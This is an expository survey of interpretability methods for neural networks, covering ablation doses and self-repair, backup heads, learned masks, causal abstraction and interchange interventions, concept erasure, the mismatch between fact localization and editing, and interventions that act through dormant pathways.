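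Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on a prompt and $a'$ its value on the partner prompt. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron keeps its own value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes its partner's value. Any replacement value $v$ has the dose $\lambda(v) = 2(m - v)/\Delta$.

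Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Let a dose of 1 be the neuron's value on the true statement, 0 the midpoint of the pair, and −1 the value on the partner. Replacing the true statement's value with 0 then gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2, mean ablation gives a dose of 0, as intended. But for another pair with values of 2.6 and 2.4, the same average gives a dose of −5. Resampling gives a random dose, because the replacement value may come from a statement with the same answer or the opposite one.

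The same ablation method can thus give very different doses to different prompts, which may be part of why self-repair looked so noisy. In GPT-2 Small, for example, mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs when applied to one name mover, and for 8% when applied to another.

With the core at a chosen dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of later directions, meaning single neurons or other fixed vectors that a component adds to the hidden state. A direction's contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is the margin lost when it takes its partner-prompt value, with the core dosed in both runs. They found that

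$$E_r(\lambda) \approx \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is direction $r$'s contribution at dose 0. A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

One Gemma neuron has a fitted contribution of −0.33 − 0.73$\lambda$ on true statements. This is −1.06 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), −0.33 when the core is neutral ($\lambda = 0$) and +0.40 when the core has its partner's value ($\lambda = -1$). Neutralising the core therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, which might look as if the neuron had started compensating for the ablation. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the neuron was already opposing the core's signal in the intact model, and its contribution rose because the ablation left less of that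 signal to oppose.

The core could affect 81 of the directions the researchers had selected, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions are weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the researchers had selected directions whose weights favour or suppress words about truth. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was within 9% of the direction's range. The size of a slope correlated with how closely the direction's input weights matched the core's output (0.55 to 0.82 across models). Weights can partly predict the strength of the response, but not whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

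The evidence for a gradual response is stronger than for a straight line. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the two test doses. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the law holds at most between −1 and +1. The evidence also comes mainly from one task with two possible answers. The dose requires a partner prompt, which ordinary text doesn't provide, so these results can't yet overturn Rushing and Nanda's conclusion about ordinary text.

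### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name task, using two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in the known circuit that come late enough for the core to affect them, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The steepest slope was −0.886, for a negative name mover, and the next steepest was −0.127. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers dosed the strongest negative name mover along with the core.

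Gradually weakening the name movers can help decide between the two accounts. A backup that switches on should do little until the name movers' output falls below some threshold, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion. Gong and colleagues ran this experiment to check their own method. As they cut the name movers' outputs from full strength to zero in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no threshold. The backups were also active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 to the margin.

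This favours the dose account, but the term "counterweight" can also mislead because it suggests constant opposition. A negative slope means only that a head contributes less when the core's signal is stronger. The eight backups together favour the right name both before and after the removal, so they still help while the name movers work, but less than they could. Constant opposition better describes the negative name movers.

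The accounts conflict over individual heads. Gong and colleagues' main example of a dormant backup is head 6 of layer 10, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, this head's slope was indistinguishable from zero. They changed two name movers instead of three and swapped in values from a partner prompt instead of zeros. Either difference in method might explain the conflict. With a second way of choosing reference values, all ten heads had reliable slopes, so the result for a weak head depends on such choices.

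Estimates of how much rescaling contributes also disagree. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in their audit to it, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two percentages are shares of different quantities, and swapping in a partner's value doesn't necessarily shorten the hidden state, whereas deletion usually does. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backups kept 81% of their growth, which puts rescaling's share between the other two estimates.

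Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out a component that has no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation. For the name task, the data mostly point to a graded response in which some heads help more and others hinder less.

### Kept alone and removed alone

Self-repair matters for learned masks because a mask and an ablation can test the same component in opposite surroundings. A preserving mask keeps a component while replacing most of the network. An ordinary ablation removes it while everything else stays in place and can respond. In the invented model with heads A, B and C, the full margin is 5, and the two tests give opposite rankings:

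| | Margin lost if only this head is removed | Margin if only this head is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Head A (main) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Head B (backup) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Head C (independent) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing one head at a time ranks C first because no other head compensates for its loss. Keeping one head at a time ranks A first and C last. A preserving mask limited to two heads would keep A and C, for a margin of 4.5, and leave out B, the backup. A switching mask limited to two heads would remove A and B, leaving a margin of 1.5, because removing A without B has little effect. A switching mask limited to one head would remove C, which isn't in the best pair, so no single ranking gives the best switching mask of every size.

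Wang and colleagues devised a test for circuits that leave out backups. Let $F(C)$ be the average margin when only the components in $C$ are active, and let $M$ be the whole model. The circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of $C$,

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K).$$

In the invented model, the circuit with A and C fails the test when $K$ is A, because its margin drops to 1.5 while the full model's drops only to 4. Wang and colleagues' circuit passed for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search found subsets for which the circuit's margin and the model's differed by up to 3.09, when the full model's margin with nothing removed was 3.56.

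Gong and colleagues applied a version of this test to a circuit without the backups, replacing all other heads with their averages. The effect of removing the name movers from this circuit differed from the effect in the whole model by 0.47. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest cut the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a difference of 0.50. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown, cut it to 0.18. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains the right backups.

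Preserving masks also replace the negative name movers, which oppose the main heads, with fixed values. The negative name movers then can't weaken their opposition when a main head is missing, so this kind of self-repair can't lower that head's score. But they also can't oppose the main heads, so the mask measures a component's effect without opposition, which may be larger than its effect in the full network.

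When DiffMask masks a hidden state, the layers above it stay intact and can compensate for the loss. If they do, the state looks as removable as one the model never used.

A search for backup components can also start from a learned mask. A researcher can remove the components the mask keeps and measure which of the others then have a larger effect. With $n$ remaining components, Gong and colleagues' method needs $2n + 1$ runs per prompt in addition to the original run. That is practical for a few hundred attention heads, but not for the 3.9 million connections in CodeLlama-13B.

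## From importance to causal role

Even a complete list of the components that matter for a behaviour, including backups, wouldn't show what any of them does. Suppose a network decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s, and ablating one of its states changes the answer. This doesn't show that the state keeps the count, because that conclusion conflates four claims that each need their own evidence.

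| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The state contains the count | A probing classifier can work out the count from the state |
| The output depends on the state | The output changes when something else replaces the state |
| The output depends on the count in the state | The output changes when the count changes and the rest of the state stays the same |
| The state holds the running total of a counting algorithm | For many different counts, the output changes as the algorithm predicts |

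A learned mask is evidence that the output depends on the set of states it keeps, given one choice of replacement values. Neither the mask nor DiffMask's classifiers identify which information in those states the later layers use. The output can also depend on a state for reasons unrelated to the information of interest, as with the registers in image models.

### Swapping in a value from another input

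An interchange intervention can test a component's role because it sets the component to a chosen alternative value, and a hypothesis about the role makes a definite prediction for that value. Take the sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1 again. A researcher thinks that a few units in the recurrent layer hold the running difference, the number of 8s so far minus the number of 1s. After five digits the difference is +2. The last 1 lowers it to +1, so the answer is yes, there are more 8s than 1s.

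To test this, the researcher runs the network on a second sequence, the source, and copies the values of those units after its fifth digit into the first run. The network then processes the final 1 as usual. A rival hypothesis is that the units hold only the number of 8s and that other units count the 1s. The two hypotheses predict different answers for some sources:

| First five digits of the source | If the units hold the difference | If the units hold the number of 8s |
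|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 3, 3, 3 | +2 − 1 = +1, so yes | Two 8s and two 1s, so no |
| 8, 8, 8, 1, 1 | +1 − 1 = 0, so no | Three 8s and two 1s, so yes |
| 1, 3, 1, 3, 8 | −1 − 1 = −2, so no | One 8 and two 1s, so no |

Suppose the researcher instead sets the units to zero, and that zero stands for a difference of 0 under one hypothesis and a count of 0 under the other. Both hypotheses predict that the answer changes to no, so the ablation would show that the units matter but not whether they represent a difference or a count.

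The swap has to leave the rest of the recurrent state unchanged. Copying the whole state would give the same result as running the network on 8, 8, 3, 3, 3, 1, because the layer has no other record of the earlier digits. That test would only confirm again that the network answers correctly.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of test into a general theory. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, then assigns each variable its own set of network parts. The remaining parts go into a leftover group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable's parts always has the same result as intervening on the variable. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

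Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". For the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". If we replace the first input's result for its first pair with the source's, both results are "no match", and the algorithm's answer becomes "true".

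This is a demanding prediction, because neither original run gave that answer and a part that only carried the source's answer couldn't produce it. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of an input and a source. Swapping both variables, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement the algorithm, and it matched the algorithm on all of them.

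Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the hidden state that puts one variable in a few coordinates, and swaps only those coordinates. Geiger's group found a rotation under which a trained network implemented the shape algorithm too.

Ablation fits into the same theory, but with a much less detailed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues model it with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the ablation has happened. No variable represents the concept or the values it might take. They describe circuits in the same way, with a switch for whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. They conclude that ablation can test whether a model uses a concept but doesn't show how the model uses it.

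The richer test requires someone to propose the algorithm first. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to avoid this by dividing the hidden state into subspaces without any hypothesis. Their method looks for a rotation in which each state has a close neighbour within every subspace. They then swapped one subspace at a time in GPT-2, where earlier work had established what certain components pass on. Their division averaged 0.71 on a measure of how concentrated the effects were, where 0 means an even spread over subspaces, compared with 0.21 for a random division. Someone still has to work out what each subspace represents.

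### Erasing one concept from a state

Concept erasure aims at the claim in between, that the output depends on a particular piece of information. It removes one concept from a state and leaves the rest as intact as possible. (One version is called amnesic probing.) If a unit vector $v$ encodes the concept, the simplest method is

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v,$$

which sets the state's component along $v$ to zero. By Geiger and colleagues' criterion, the erasure succeeds if the behaviour tied to the concept fails and other behaviours don't change. LEACE, a linear method, makes a concept unpredictable to linear classifiers while distorting the states as little as possible.

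Erasure results are hard to interpret when concepts have overlapping directions. If two concepts have unit directions with cosine $\rho$, removing one direction leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the other concept's squared contribution. At a cosine of 0.5, 75% remains, and if the directions are exactly opposite, nothing remains. A drop in performance after erasing concept B may therefore come from damage to concept A.

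Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace by hand. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. They gave features A and B opposite directions. Across 30 such models, LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but also more than doubled the average error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

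They then kept $E$ fixed and trained the output layer to stop reporting B. The B output fell almost to zero without affecting A. It also became useless for detection, with an average score of 0.505 over 100 models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Resetting only B's bias in $b$ to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815.

An invented example shows why. Suppose B contributes 0.3 and training has lowered the bias to −0.5. The sum is −0.2 with B and −0.5 without it, and ReLU turns both into 0. With the bias back at −0.1, the sums are 0.2 and −0.1, so ReLU outputs 0.2 with B and 0 without it.

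The recovery was partial. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Taking the absolute value of the hidden sum raised the output, but the detection score fell to 0.159 because the output was higher for inputs without B.

With $E$ fixed, the hidden state had to keep its information about B, so finding that information there was expected. When Samanta and colleagues also trained $E$, at the same rate as the output layer, restoring the bias brought detection only to 0.501, and the score of a linear probe of the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors still detected some information about B.

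This is a toy network, and language models may behave differently, but it gives a clean case in which a state contains information that the output no longer depends on. Ablating the state's B content would correctly show that the B output doesn't depend on it, but would not be evidence that the network had lost it.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often check a claim about where a behaviour is located in a model by editing that location and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the restoring method that Guo and colleagues applied to diffusion models, to measure how much of the answer each group of feed-forward layers could restore.

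They then changed the same facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer. For example, it can make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME's designers had chosen layer 6 for GPT-J from average tracing results. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits at a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

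ROME leaves little variance to explain because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even when they made the editing problem as similar to tracing as possible, by editing the model to give the right answer for a corrupted subject, choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

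They conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the network runs, while editing shows where an intervention can change its output. Layers gradually add information to a token's state, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the opposite inference, from a successful edit to the location of a behavior. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With probing classifiers, they found the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked far better than the same edit to 16 random heads.

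Wang and Veitch's next experiments cast doubt on this evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness. They replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimised by gradient descent and restricted to the chosen heads. These edits worked about as well as the same training applied to every head in the model, but optimised edits at random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full training, and none of those five stood out in the probing results.

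The same doubt applies to masks that learn their replacement values, such as those De Cao and colleagues used to flip verbs. Every training run of one version chose unit 776, which is better evidence that grammatical number is located there than the flips are, since the runs would probably have chosen different units if others had worked equally well.

### Swaps that act through an unused pathway

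Even a swap that changes the answer exactly as predicted can do so through a part of the network that normally has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. DAS can learn a single direction $v$ and swap only the component along it:

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ using three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

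For an input of 1, a source of 5 and the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores the third unit, the swap changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should after a successful swap of $x$. The first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the second turns it into an effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, and measured how much swapping the value along it lowered the model's margin for the correct name.

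| What they swapped | Fall in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the feed-forward layer in block 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that the layer's output weights can transmit | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction DAS found in the hidden state after block 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction inside the layer removed nearly half the margin, even though swapping the whole layer slightly raised it. This may be because the layer contains two parts whose effects cancel, like parts A and B in the earlier table of removals, and the single-direction swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues also show that swapping a single direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the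 fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", mainly because the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the unit that produces the output. But the output weights (0, 2, 1) can transmit only part of that direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By the test in the third row of the table, the genuine direction therefore also counts as an illusion.

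They add that the small network's copying of its input can be described in two ways, as in $x - x + x$, and that neither description is more real. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy example, where a rotation of the hidden units exchanges the roles of the directions. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer with other components.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as about 85% on one reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues prefer the margin because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

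The reply does show that the result in the third row isn't enough by itself to reject a direction. The first row is harder to dismiss, because in ordinary operation the layer as a whole doesn't pass on the position of the names in a way that helps the swap. An account of how GPT-2 solves the task therefore shouldn't give the layer that role. Wu and colleagues would still count a well-supported case as a discovery about latent structure, which is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes that structure for the mechanism GPT-2 normally uses.

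### States the network never produces

Dormant pathways are one consequence of a more general problem, which is that interventions create states that don't occur on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found a shift away from natural states in all three of the widely used methods they measured, including DAS.

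Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $d$ with $Wd = 0$ doesn't change the result. Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, which Grant and colleagues illustrate with four inputs and three ReLU units. The network chooses class A if the units sum to more than 0, and class B otherwise.

- The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). They activate the first and second unit respectively.
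- The natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). They activate no unit.
- The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding this difference to either B state changes the decision to A, as expected of an "A direction". For the second B state, the change comes from the first unit, which natural A states also use. For the first B state, it comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive in every natural state of both classes.

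The experiment is sound evidence that the vector can change the decision, but it is misleading as evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and an extra number from the context. With the patched state, the network switches to C when that number is above 0.75, although natural states don't lead to C at any value below 1. The intervention therefore looks successful in tests that only use values of 0.75 or less.

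Their remedy adds a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They don't claim it eliminates hidden pathways, and they leave open how to detect the harmful ones.

#### Planting pathways to test the detectors

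Testing a detector requires cases with known answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) creates such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so the models' answers don't change. An intervention can activate them, and rerunning the intervention with the pathways switched off shows whether its success depended on them. The tasks are to choose between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she".

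On the pronoun task, measuring how far the altered state was from normal ones failed to distinguish genuine successes from interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway in all four models. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, because the interventions that used a planted pathway were often closer to the natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the state change the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one.

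Their own detector examines the layers after the intervention. It keeps every neuron there within the range it has on normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's margin disappears. When a planted pathway drove neurons outside their usual range, the detector scored 0.82 to 1.00. A kind of pathway that was harder to detect spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. On these pathways, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the activity towards that of similar natural runs before limiting the ranges helped in most of those cases, but no version of the detector was reliable.

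Optimised interventions were especially likely to use the pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%. A learned direction's high success rate is therefore poor evidence of how the model normally works, at least where such pathways exist.

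How often such pathways exist in ordinary models is less clear. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the main directions of the state. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the verb task showed this dependence, although Liu and Chen call them only candidates. Their check caught 80% to 94% of the planted pathways that produced out-of-range activity but at most 2.6% of those that stayed in range, so the low rates can't rule out subtler cases.

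### When importance is enough

Many uses of ablation and learned masks don't require a claim about causal role. Someone choosing which of a thousand heads to study needs a ranking that puts the relevant ones near the top, and can test hypotheses about them afterwards. Causal tracing has been useful in this way. Hase and colleagues credit it with helping to reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the last token of a subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

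Pruning requires even less. If replacing a head with a constant leaves the outputs unchanged on the inputs the model will receive, an engineer can delete the head without knowing what it did. The risk is that the test inputs may not be representative.

A targeted edit needs only to work and have few side effects. Wang and Veitch's single-head edits made the model more truthful even though truthfulness was not located in any one of those heads. Liu and Chen restrict their warning to claims about the natural mechanism. A direction that works through a hidden pathway may still be a good way to control the model.

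Anyone relying on such an edit still has reason to test it in varied contexts, because of the delayed effects that Grant and colleagues describe. Permanently removing knowledge is even more demanding. In Samanta and colleagues' network, the B output was silent, but changing one number partly restored it.
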